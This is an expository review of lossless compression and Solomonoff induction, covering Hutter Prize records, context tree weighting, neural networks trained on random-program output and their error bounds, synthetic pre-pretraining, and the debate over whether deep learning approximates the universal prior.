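Marcus Hutter has funded the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia since 2006, on the grounds that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. The original file had 100 million bytes, and in 2020 he switched to a larger file, enwik9, and raised the fund to €500,000. The program has to run in under 50 hours with less than 10 GB of memory. Beating the record by 1% wins about 1% of the fund, and smaller improvements win nothing.

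Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll hold the record with fx2-cmix, at 110,793,128 bytes. Their entry is dated 3 September 2024 and was still the record in June 2026, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. It won them €7,950, and the eight awards since 2006 total €37,895. Progress under these limits has been slow, as the record for enwik9 has fallen only about 5% since 2019. At least one more recent submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on fx2-cmix and, among other changes, adds a small pretrained neural network with 23,002 bytes of weights.

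Compressors have improved faster without the prize's limits. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a program called cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 MB on Mahoney's benchmark by November 2026. That ranking is separate from the prize, so first place there isn't a prize record. Tommy He (2026) of Tufa Labs showed with *tufazip* that a neural network can do well as the only predictor. *Tufazip* reached 105.39 MB, but took about a week on two high-end GPUs. The twelve entries above it in November all combined a neural network with hand-built models.

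A winning total is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of enwik9, with an ordinary PC as the universal machine. Entrants gain nothing by hiding Wikipedia in the decompressor, since its size counts toward the total. But the score measures compression of one fixed file, and the rules let entrants tune their programs to that file even if the programs fail on everything else. The improvements in *fx2-cmix* include a better order for the articles and a transform designed for Wikipedia's format. In a talk called *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) said that recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9, though PAQ8 doesn't seem to have this problem. Fraser also asked whether a system that scores better is more intelligent. A new file that nobody had seen before the deadline would be a better test of that.

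### Patterns outside the class

Context trees can't learn to predict a counting sequence, however much data they get. Writing the whole numbers one after another in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) gives the sequence 11011100101... A program of a few lines can print this forever, so Solomonoff induction would make only a limited number of mistakes on it. But in the long run, 0 and 1 follow every context equally often, whatever the context's length. (The sequence has slightly too many 1s, because every number starts with a 1, but this surplus becomes a smaller share of the sequence as the numbers get longer.) The estimates at all the leaves therefore approach 50%, and CTW's log loss approaches one bit per bit, the same as guessing, even with a larger D.

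Other patterns are within the class but take far too much data to learn. Suppose each bit matches the bit 20 places earlier 90% of the time. To use that earlier bit, a context tree must also split on the 19 irrelevant bits in between, so it needs 2^20 (about a million) leaves. CTW must then learn the same 90% bias separately at every leaf.

Arithmetic poses the same problem. In a file of random sums such as 4821+3967=8788, the first digit of the answer depends mainly on the first digits of the two numbers, but the tree has to split on everything in between. A deep enough tree could memorise earlier sums, but it would still have no rule for adding. Ten-digit numbers form about 10^20 possible pairs, so almost every sum in a realistic file would be new.

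Context mixing can get around some of this, because an engineer can add a special model for each pattern. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) describes one example, the match model, which looks for an earlier passage identical to the most recent text and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. An engineer could also include a model that counts or does addition, but would first have to notice that one would help predict the data.

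## Training neural networks on the output of random programs

Nobody knows a shortcut like context tree weighting's for richer classes, such as all short programs. But sampling from a class can be easy even when averaging over it is infeasible. For example, we can draw a random string from M by running a universal machine on coin flips, even though nobody can calculate M(x). A neural network trained on enough of these strings might learn to predict roughly as the average would. This is another form of amortisation, since each later prediction takes only one pass through the network.

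### Why the best network is a Bayesian mixture

Suppose we train a network like this.

1. Draw an environment at random from a prior, so that environment ν comes up with probability w(ν).
2. Let the environment generate a sequence of n symbols.
3. Have the network predict each symbol from the ones before it, then adjust its parameters slightly to reduce the log loss.
4. Repeat millions of times, drawing a new environment each time.

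The network receives no label identifying the environment. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new environment only by using the symbols it has received so far.

For example, suppose half the environments are fair coins and the other half are coins that always land heads. Out of 1,600 training sequences, about 800 come from the always-heads coins, and about 100 of the rest begin with three heads. The network can't tell these 900 sequences apart after three flips. The next flip is heads in all 800 of the first group and about 50 of the other 100, so the network gets the lowest log loss by giving heads a probability of 850/900, or 94%. Bayesian updating gives the same answer, because after three heads the always-heads coin has a weight of 8/9.

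The general proof is short. The training procedure produces the sequence x with probability ξ(x), the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all environments. This is the Bayesian mixture for the prior w. If the network gives x a probability of ρ(x), its average total log loss is

sum over all x of ξ(x) · (−log2 ρ(x)) = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, which is the loss of a predictor that predicts with ξ itself. D(ξ‖ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits by which the network's loss exceeds H(ξ). It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ and ξ are the same. The network with the lowest loss is therefore the Bayesian mixture, whatever the environments are.

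The proof assumes that the network can represent ξ, that training finds the best parameters, and that there are unlimited samples. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that test the result on data for which an exact mixture is known. In one, Mikulik and others trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, on sequences of coin flips. The LSTMs matched the exact Bayesian predictor on new coins, and the researchers could map the networks' internal states to the counts of heads and tails that the exact predictor keeps.

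A harder experiment used coins whose bias changes at unknown times. Over 256 flips, the trained networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits). The networks also learned the prior, since a network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, just as the exact algorithm for the first pattern does.

### Learning from random programs

If the training sequences come from M, the same argument leads to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with limits on the programs' length, running time and output. They proved that the distribution of the samples converges to M as these limits rise. Many programs stop printing early, so the loss only counts the symbols a program printed. This makes the network's target the version of M whose predictions add up to one.

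Their universal machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a memory tape, two raise or lower the number under the pointer, two mark the start and end of a loop, and one prints the number. The machine picks each new instruction at random when it first reaches that point in the program. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

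Only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything without a simple regular pattern. One way to increase this share is to make some instructions more likely than others. Grau-Moya and colleagues, like Sterkenburg, proved that the prior stays universal if the distribution over programs is computable, gives every finite program some probability, and makes the probability of a program's first n instructions shrink to zero as n grows. Choosing each instruction according to the previous two avoids pairs that cancel out, such as raising a number and immediately lowering it. This increased the share of programs with less regular output from 0.02% to 2.5%. The published results don't benefit from this change because the networks had already trained on the earlier programs.

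Grau-Moya and colleagues compared LSTMs, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and three simpler recurrent networks, two of which had an external memory. Each came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had only six layers. The researchers trained every network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols and tested it on 6,000 new ones.

They trained separate networks on three kinds of data. The first came from random context trees with a maximum depth of 24, for which context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture. The largest transformer matched the total loss of context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. On a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The networks learned to average over the trees from examples alone, without the formula that makes this average fast to compute.

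The second kind of data came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting digits. Each network trained on all of them at once and had to infer the task from the examples in each sequence. Larger networks did better, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for the third kind, the output of random BrainPhoque programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the program that generated each sequence, with unnecessary instructions removed, to calculate an upper limit on the mixture's loss. Each remaining instruction adds log2(7), or about 2.8 bits, to the limit, so Solomonoff induction can lose at most about 56 bits on the output of a 20-instruction program. All the networks lost less than this limit on average, without seeing the programs.

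The networks could beat the limit and still be far from Solomonoff induction. The limit counts only one program for each sequence, while the exact mixture counts every program that prints it, so the exact mixture's loss could be much lower. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the limit as "rather loose". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators (2026)* makes the related objection that a low log loss doesn't establish that a network weights programs by 2^-length. The proof above implies that a network with the lowest possible loss would match a mixture with those weights, but nobody knows the lowest possible loss for program output.

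The networks can't have succeeded by memorising programs, except very short ones. A particular program of seven instructions comes up about once in 820,000 samples, or about 78 times in training. One with ten instructions comes up once in 280 million samples, so most ten-instruction programs never appeared in training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested networks trained on program output on the other two kinds of data. The transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks. The LSTMs transferred best to the context trees, where they were compared with a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. That predictor is easy to beat, since many random context trees produce more of one symbol than the other, and even Laplace's rule does better on those. So the networks learned something reusable, but the experiment doesn't show that they learned anything close to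 universal prediction.

A fixed network also does a limited amount of computation for each symbol. Imitating a program that runs for 1,000 steps could take about 1,000 layers, unless the network finds a shortcut. Such shortcuts sometimes exist, and in chess one can partly replace search. Genewein and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to evaluate chess positions from 530 million examples scored by Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches through possible moves. Without searching, the transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Its rating was about 2,300, against 2,711 for Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, so it would earn about 9% of the points in a match between them.

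### Does synthetic data help with real text?

Random programs could still be useful if they prepared a network to learn from human data. A language model normally starts with random parameters and trains on text. In "pre-pretraining", it first trains on synthetic data. The usual measure of success is perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits per token (a word or part of a word). Reducing perplexity by 6% reduces the log loss by about 0.09 bits per token.

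One of the best results comes from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, based on their neighbours. A neural network with random parameters supplies the rule, so each rule is a random program of a restricted kind. A file compressor screens out the simplest runs, and the language model first learns to predict the rest. The paper reports up to 6% lower perplexity on web text, mathematics and code, and learning up to 1.6 times as fast, for models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on ordinary web text.

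In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on these gains. They reproduced the experiment with cellular automata and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then lowered the standard deviation, from 1 to 0.02, of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. Models with and without pre-pretraining both improved, but those without it improved more, and the difference between them disappeared. Much of the original benefit may have come from correcting poor initial values.

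Stern and colleagues then tested the method in other settings and also used strings of matching brackets. Hu and others had earlier reported that such strings reduced the perplexity of a billion-parameter model by about 2%. Stern and colleagues' results depended on how much text was available and whether the synthetic data counted against the computing budget.

| Setting | Result of starting with synthetic data |
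|---|---|
| Extra computation, 50 or 100 million tokens of text | Lower loss, even with the better starting point |
| Extra computation, 1 billion tokens of text | No advantage |
| Same total computation, 100 million tokens of text | Worse than rereading the same text |
| Same total computation, 50 billion tokens in all | No advantage over text alone |

The models also forgot what they had learned from the synthetic data once they moved on to text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of text. On other language tests, models trained with synthetic data did better in only a few cases, all with the smallest computing budget.

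By contrast, *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which appeared in the same month, calls the benefits of synthetic pretraining "already well-established". It uses a language model to search for data-generating programs and scores each program by how well a network trained on its output learns a real task. This is a sensible way to find a better distribution over programs than random sampling, but Stern and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that the benefits are so well established.

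Stern and colleagues didn't directly test Grau-Moya and colleagues' proposal to mix existing data with the output of random programs on a universal machine, because none of the datasets they tested came from such programs. However, cellular automata and brackets had the best published results, and neither beat ordinary text with the same computing budget. The evidence so far suggests that synthetic data can give a model a useful bias when text is very scarce, but that this soon becomes unnecessary as more text is added.

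### A small average error can hide a large one

A real network never matches its mixture exactly. Genewein and colleagues divide a network's log loss in an environment μ into three parts: the randomness of μ, the extra loss of the exact mixture M, and D(M‖ρ), the gap between M and the network. This division is correct on average over the prior but not for a single environment, because D(M‖ρ) averages over the sequences M produces, and a network might do badly on the sequences μ produces.

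Li and Teng worked out how large the difference can be. If D(ξ‖ρ) is at most η bits, the network loses at most η bits more than the exact mixture over a whole sequence, on average over the prior. They measure total squared error, as in Solomonoff's bound. They report that they drafted their proofs with AI tools and then checked them.

The network's total error, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, exceeds the mixture's by at most ln 2 · η, which is less than 0.007 when η = 0.01. This is because the network's average error is exactly the sum of the mixture's average error and the squared distance between the mixture's predictions and the network's, and this squared distance is at most ln 2 · η.

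For a single environment of prior weight w, the guarantee is much weaker:

total error ≤ about 1.1 · (log2(1/w) + η/w).

If w = 2^-20, which is close to the weight of a particular seven-instruction BrainPhoque program, then log2(1/w) is 20 and η/w is about 10,500. The exact mixture's total error is at most 14, but the bound for the network is about 11,500.

Both results can be true because such an environment supplies only about one training sequence in a million. An extra loss of 10,500 bits on each of those sequences raises the network's average loss by only 0.01 bits, so training to minimise the average does very little to correct the problem.

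### The rare-prefix construction

Li and Teng also proved that nobody can improve the η/w term by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. To do this, they designed a predictor that is almost perfect on average but terrible in one environment.

1. Choose an environment that always prints the same binary sequence z. Choose some opening part of z, called the prefix, and let q be the probability that the exact mixture gives it.
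2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except on the next N bits of z after the prefix. Give each of those bits a probability of one half.
3. Work out what this costs on average. A sequence drawn from the mixture reaches any one of the changed predictions with a probability of at most q, and each change then costs at most one bit. The average log loss therefore rises by at most qN bits.
4. Set N to η/q, rounded down, so that the rise is at most η.
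5. Run the predictor in the chosen environment. It reaches all N changed predictions every time, and each one adds one half to the squared error.

With η = 0.01 and q = 2^-20, N is 10,485, so the predictor guesses at random for that many bits in a row on a predetermined sequence. This adds about 5,200 to its total error.

The construction harms prediction most when q is as small as possible. q can't be smaller than w, because the environment always prints the prefix and so contributes w to the prefix's probability. Li and Teng therefore looked for environments that their prefixes identify almost completely. One example prints twenty 1s, a 0, twenty patternless bits, and then 0s forever. The exact mixture predicts the patternless bits poorly, but after seeing them it loses only a fixed number of further bits on the endless 0s. The altered predictor treats thousands of those 0s as coin flips.

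Replacing twenty with larger numbers gives infinitely many environments of this kind. For the universal prior, the possible error is of order η · 2^K(μ). Each extra bit of complexity doubles this possible error but adds only about 0.7 to the upper bound on the exact mixture's error.

The altered predictor is artificial. A real network that had learned to continue long runs of 0s would probably do well in this environment, even if it had never seen the prefix. The theorem shows that a low average loss can't rule out failures like this, not that training produces them. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find them. With q = 2^-20, a network could assign probability 1/2 to each of the 256 bits after the prefix and raise its average loss by at most 0.00024 bits, and a test with 6,000 random sequences would probably not include the prefix.

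An η of 0.01 is also optimistic. It is close to the gap measured for the coins with changing biases, where an exact algorithm was available. For networks trained on BrainPhoque programs, η is unknown.

### When the test prior differs from the training prior

People rarely use a network on exactly the mixture of tasks it trained on. Li and Teng consider a test prior that gives each environment at most C times its weight in training. Compared with the exact mixture for the test prior, the network's average extra error is at most

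ln 2 · (√log2(C) + √(Cη))².

If the test contains only one family of tasks, in the same relative proportions as in training, C is one divided by that family's share of the training prior. The table gives the limits for a perfect network and for one with η = 0.01.

| Family's share of training | Limit with η = 0 | Limit with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 8.9 |
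| 0.1% | 6.9 | 28 |
| 2^-20 (about one in a million) | 14 | 7,900 |

The network's imperfection matters little for common families but outweighs every other factor for rare ones. One remedy is to train more on the rare tasks that matter. Raising a family's share of the training mixture from one in a million to 1% lowers the limit from 7,900 to 8.9, provided the network approximates the new mixture as closely as it did the old one.

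The same formula applies to fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new tasks. If the new tasks make up 10% of the data and the old ones 90%, then with η = 0.01 the limit is 3.2 on the new tasks and about 0.17 on the old ones. This is a reason to keep some of the old data when fine-tuning.

Changing the universal machine is another kind of shift. If an interpreter between two machines takes c bits, the exact universal mixture for one machine has a penalty proportional to c when the test environments come from the other. For an imperfect network, C can be as large as 4^c, so the limit includes a term of order 4^c · η. A c of 10 already gives the last row of the table, and real interpreters are far longer than ten bits. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about how a network trained on random BrainPhoque programs will perform on short Python programs.

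Li and Teng suggest that their theorem supports combining real data with the output of random programs, but it does so only if the combination gives important tasks a larger share of the training data. Human-written text already gives a large share to tasks people care about, so the theorem is also compatible with Stern and colleagues' finding that text is hard to beat.

### Training on finite data

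So far, η has measured the distance to the exact mixture without accounting for how much data the network needed. Li and Teng also study a network trained on m sequences. Its distance from the mixture has three parts, which come from the limits of the network, imperfect training, and the finite sample. They prove that the probability that the last part exceeds any fixed amount falls exponentially as m grows.

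The average log loss can still be infinite. Suppose each example is a single fair coin flip, and we have to choose between a predictor that is certain of 0 and one that gives 1 a probability of one quarter. With probability 2^-m, all m training examples are 0 and the first predictor fits them best. Its loss is then infinite if a 1 appears later, and any chance of an infinite loss makes the average infinite. Squared error avoids this because it can't exceed 2 on any one prediction, and Li and Teng use it to get a finite bound on the average.

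The exponential rate is less helpful than it sounds because, in the proof, it depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every sequence of 256 bits is possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^-256, and the bound is uninformative until there are more than 10^150 training sequences. Real networks need far less data because they generalise from one sequence to another, which the proof doesn't account for.

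Li and Teng propose two changes to training that would protect rare environments, but report no experiments on either. The first is to divide the tasks into categories and minimise the extra loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. The network doesn't need the category labels after training, but someone has to choose the categories beforehand. The second is to minimise the average of the squared total log loss, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. The η/w term then becomes its square root, or about 102 for the numbers above. But here η measures the shortfall in squared loss, which may be harder to keep small, and the bound also grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

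### Longer sequences than in training

A network trained on 256 symbols at a time is never trained to predict the 257th. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols. The transformers' predictions worsened rapidly after step 256, whatever their size, and their errors were often about ten times as large as those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences. Genewein and colleagues think the transformers probably failed because the codes that represent each symbol's position took values that hadn't occurred in training. Context tree weighting doesn't have this problem because its formula is the same at every length.

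This failure doesn't contradict any of the theorems. Some of Li and Teng's bounds cover infinite sequences, but they require the network to stay within η bits of the mixture over the whole sequence. Training on 256 symbols can only establish this for the first 256. Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem and suggest that a network might keep learning as new data arrives.

Closely matching the right Bayesian mixture in training therefore doesn't determine how a network will behave on longer sequences, or on any others that the training mixture could never produce. Two networks with the same training loss can behave quite differently on these sequences, as the transformers and LSTMs did, because each type of network has its own inductive bias.

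## Ordinary deep learning as approximate induction

Some researchers think that the inductive bias of ordinary neural networks already resembles the universal prior. If so, a network trained on photographs or web text roughly performs Solomonoff induction, without any training on random programs. Lucius Bushnaq argued for this in a talk at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He later posted the slides as *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, along with a discussion between him, Dmitry Vaintrob and a researcher who posts as Kaarel. Bushnaq described deep learning as a "cheap bargain bin approximation" and stressed that the slides weren't rigorous.

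### Parameters as programs

The argument has four steps.

1. The universal prior amounts to picking a universal machine's input tape at random. A short program leaves more of the tape unread than a long one does, and the unread bits can take any value, so exponentially more tapes run it.
2. Treat a neural network as a computer with limited time and memory, and each setting of its parameters as a program. The architecture has to be flexible enough to imitate a wide range of programs.
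3. A simple function has few details to get right, so it leaves most of the parameters free to vary. It therefore takes up exponentially more of the parameter space than a complicated function does.
4. Training rules out the settings that don't fit the data. Simple functions still take up most of the remaining space, so a search that stops somewhere in it will probably stop at a simple one.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each. A function that requires specific values for 100 of them and allows any values for the rest takes up 2^-800 of the parameter space. One that requires specific values for 110 takes up 2^-880, a fraction about 10^24 times smaller.

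In practice, parameters are rarely completely fixed or completely free. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures the cases in between.

### How singular learning theory measures simplicity

A model is singular if different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour in ways that vary across the parameter space. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, gives an example. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network does.

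This symmetry exists almost everywhere in the space, so it doesn't favour one function over another. Murfet is more interested in the symmetries that differ between regions, because they reflect different ways of modelling the data. For example, if a function doesn't use some neuron, the weights out of that neuron can be zero, and then the weights into it can be anything.

The theory describes this freedom with a number called the learning coefficient. For example, suppose regions A and B of a parameter space are both squares in which two parameters, w₁ and w₂, run from −1 to 1. In A the error is w₁², so the second parameter doesn't matter. In B it is w₁² + w₂². If we accept errors up to one millionth, the acceptable settings form a strip covering 0.1% of the square in A and a disc covering 0.00008% in B. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the strip's area by a factor of 10 and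 the disc's by a factor of 100. In each region, the area is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power of the learning coefficient, which is ½ in A and 1 in B.

For a Bayesian learner with n data points, a solution with learning coefficient λ adds about λ · log2(n) bits of log loss. After a million data points, this is about 10 bits for A and 20 bits for B, so if both fit equally well, A gets about a thousand times the weight of B. Context tree weighting similarly adds about ½ · log2(n) bits for each coin whose bias it has to learn. The penalty in Solomonoff's bound, K(μ), doesn't grow with n, so the learning coefficient is not simply Kolmogorov complexity. However, Bushnaq mentions a result by Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge that the learning coefficient is, in a sense, a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity for a noisy kind of Turing machine.

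Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, and it assumes that all the data comes independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption rules out the situations where Solomonoff induction is most attractive, such as predicting what happens after conditions change. Bushnaq (2025) tried to remove it in *From SLT to AIT*, which derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that also holds outside the training distribution, though the bound still doesn't cover gradient descent.

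### Measuring the prior of a random network

The third step of Bushnaq's argument is partly testable, because anyone can set a network's parameters at random and look at what it computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

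The researchers studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so 128 output bits describe each function, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. They drew 100 million random settings for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded which function each one computed. A function's prior probability is the share of settings that produce it.

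Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind gzip. The measure is roughly a count of the new patterns found while scanning the string. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a typical random string scores close to the maximum.

A function of complexity K turned out to have a prior probability of roughly 2^-K, but the number of such functions grows like 2^K, so the two effects cancel. For example, there are about a million times as many functions of complexity 60 as of complexity 40, but each is about a million times less likely. A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity, whereas a function chosen at random would almost certainly be very complex.

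Mingard and colleagues also weakened this bias by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the 2^K growth, so most random parameter settings gave complex functions.

In training, the networks learned the answers to 64 of the 128 inputs and had to predict the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing. The network with the strong bias predicted simple functions well, and the one with the weaker bias did much worse. Both did badly on very complex functions.

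The researchers then checked whether trained networks behave like Bayesian ones. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The researchers multiplied such chances by the prior for each level of complexity to get a Bayesian forecast of how complex the learned function would be. The forecasts were close to the results of 1,000 training runs, for both networks and several amounts of data. Mingard and others had previously found a rough match for individual functions too, across a range of networks and datasets.

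This is good evidence that the architecture supplies much of the bias, at least in small networks. The sample size and the complexity measure both limit its relevance to Solomonoff induction. A sample of 100 million is too small to directly measure the probability of a function that comes up once in a trillion draws, and nearly all the functions are rarer than that. Lempel–Ziv complexity detects only repeated patterns, so the first 128 binary digits of π score as random, as would the output of a pseudorandom generator. Even true Kolmogorov complexity would be of little use at this length, because the choice of universal machine could easily change it by more than 128 bits.

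For images, Mingard and colleagues could measure the bias only with a different stand-in for complexity, and they couldn't calculate the Bayesian forecast. But networks with a weaker bias generalised worse on two standard image datasets. In the preprint, they mention the resemblance to Solomonoff induction but leave open whether the connection is "superficial or profound".

### Networks are circuits

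Kaarel doubts that the argument about unread bits carries over from programs to networks. Bits that a program never reads can't affect its output, but the spare parts of a network usually stay connected to the rest, so they do affect its output. A network is more like a circuit, with a fixed number of steps between input and output, and a short program that runs for a billion steps may have no small equivalent circuit. Kaarel considers it an open problem whether picking circuits uniformly at random, up to some maximum size, is anything like preferring simple ones. He suspects it might work only up to a certain size.

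Kaarel also has a possible counterexample. As the layers of a suitably initialised network become infinitely wide, Bayesian learning on it becomes Gaussian process regression, a well-understood statistical method. For functions of bits, Kaarel thinks this amounts to something like fitting a polynomial, which is very different from looking for a short program. Bushnaq's argument seems to apply to these networks too, so it may lead to a false conclusion about them. Kaarel warns that he worked this out only loosely, with help from Vaintrob and an AI model.

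Mingard and colleagues point out that infinitely wide networks get low error rates on standard image datasets. Such networks could be biased enough toward simplicity to classify photographs and still have nothing to do with programs.

### Attempts at a formal connection

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method, but they prove nothing new. Their main support is that neural networks, including transformers, can in principle imitate any Turing machine. They also cite the "lottery ticket" finding that a large random network contains small subnetworks that, trained alone, can do about as well as the whole. They infer that a random network contains something close to every program, and that training gives the useful programs more weight.

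It is a big leap from a subnetwork that learns a task quickly to one that already performs it. And even if a network can represent every program, it may not give each one a weight near 2^-length. One suggestion is that a mixture of programs might correspond to a network made by averaging the weights of the networks for each program. But two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights will usually give a network that computes something else.

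In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that training a large language model approximates the universal prior and that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff induction.

1. Compress a text x with the language model and arithmetic coding. The compressed text, the model, a counter and a random seed together make a program that prints x and then samples a continuation.
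2. Build the trained model into the universal machine, so that its weights no longer count towards the program's length.
3. Add up 2^-length over all seeds to get a computable quantity, M̄(x). It can't exceed M(x), because M(x) also counts every other program that prints x.
4. Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the compressed text and so raises M̄(x) towards M(x).
5. Divide M̄ for the text plus one more token by M̄ for the text alone. The result is the model's own prediction, multiplied by a factor that is about the same for every token and disappears after rescaling.

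The third step is sound, but it gives only a lower bound, which can rise and still be far below M(x). If M(x) is 2^-60, a model that raises its probability for x from 2^-100 to 2^-90 is still about a billion times too low. The fifth step just returns the predictions it was given, as it would for Laplace's rule or any other computable predictor. The argument assumes that these predictions are close to Solomonoff's.

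The second step is a bigger problem. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters would add 112 billion bits to the length of every program if its weights were counted. Wan and Mei avoid this by changing the universal machine, but then M depends on the trained model and changes as training proceeds. One could defend this for a model that is already public, using Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of a tape that holds all available information. But the theorem is supposed to explain training, and the weights aren't available until training produces them.

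Wan and Mei also use the theory to explain, by analogy, why larger models do better and why models can learn from examples in a prompt. They ran one experiment, in which they chose ten examples for a prompt by how unsure the model was of the right answer. Hard examples led to higher accuracy than easy ones in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 0.1 to 13 percentage points. The result may be useful to people who write prompts, but many other theories of learning would also predict it.

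*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) addresses a mismatch that both earlier papers leave unresolved. Language models train on many separate documents, while Solomonoff induction predicts one long sequence. Joining the documents end to end adds information that may be meaningless, such as their order. Young instead puts a prior on universal machines, each with its own universal prior over documents. Every document shifts weight towards the machines that gave it a high probability, so training amounts to gradually changing the machine.

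Young proves that for a single sequence this gives the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. He also proves that if the documents are independent samples from some source, the usual log-loss bound for a Bayesian mixture applies to the whole dataset, so the average extra loss per document shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

Young's claim that this is the ideal way to learn from a dataset relies on de Finetti's theorem, under which data whose order doesn't matter can be treated as independent draws from an unknown source. He assumes without proof that a version of the theorem holds in the computable setting he needs. The link to real language models is only an analogy. He cites a finding that models learn better when they can't attend across document boundaries in training, but that could simply be because unrelated text interferes with learning.

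### What gradient descent can reach

Even if simple functions fill most of the parameter space, training doesn't pick a point from that space at random. It starts with random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss. Vaintrob argues that training finds efficient solutions only among those close to what the network is already doing, so a path of gradual improvements must connect the random start to the final solution.

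Parity is the standard example of a simple function with no such path. Suppose each input has 100 random bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden subset contains an odd number of 1s. Specifying the subset takes only 100 bits, and each example gives a linear equation about which positions belong to it. Gaussian elimination can find the subset from a little over 100 examples in about a million steps. Solomonoff induction would also learn the rule from few examples.

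Gradient descent gets almost no useful signal when learning the parity of an unknown subset of 100 input bits. A guess that wrongly includes or omits one bit gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with fifty such mistakes. The error doesn't fall until the guess is exactly right, and there are 2^100 possible subsets.

Vaintrob adds that a network might still solve parity by working out the elimination method, if it had already learned enough language and logic from other data. Its solution would then differ from the one the prior favours, and how it got there would depend on what else it had learned. He thinks this is common, and that networks often end up with solutions that are more modular than the most efficient ones.

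Bushnaq agrees with all this and calls his slides a simplified "0-th order toy story". That leaves a much weaker claim, that networks prefer simple functions among those that small steps can reach, and nobody has a good general description of which functions those are. Mingard and colleagues found a match between training and Bayesian forecasts, but there are only 128 parity functions of seven bits, so their experiments were too small to test an obstacle that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

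Kaarel is also unsure whether a truly Bayesian network would generalise as well as one trained by gradient descent. If it wouldn't, some of the good generalisation that Bushnaq attributes to the prior comes from gradient descent.

### Inventing concepts

Kaarel also objects that some simple ideas are hard to stumble on. The wheel is simple, yet evolution never gave an animal wheels to roll on. People invent wheels and mathematical concepts by thinking about what kind of thing would solve a problem. Kaarel compares this to a puzzle with many constraints that can be solved by reasoning but not by a series of small improvements. He suspects that gradient descent could not directly find most mathematical concepts at any scale that fits in the universe, although it might produce a system that can.

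Bushnaq replies that a learner can take small steps from moment to moment without moving in small steps over the long run, because what it has learned affects what it tries to learn next. Someone designing a car might first imagine wheels that turn without an engine, get that to work, and then return to the real problem from a better starting point. The rules for choosing what to think about can be crude at first, such as repeating whatever worked last time in a similar situation. The learner improves these rules the same way it learns everything else, by fitting patterns to its own experience, and may eventually arrive at something as sophisticated as formal logic.

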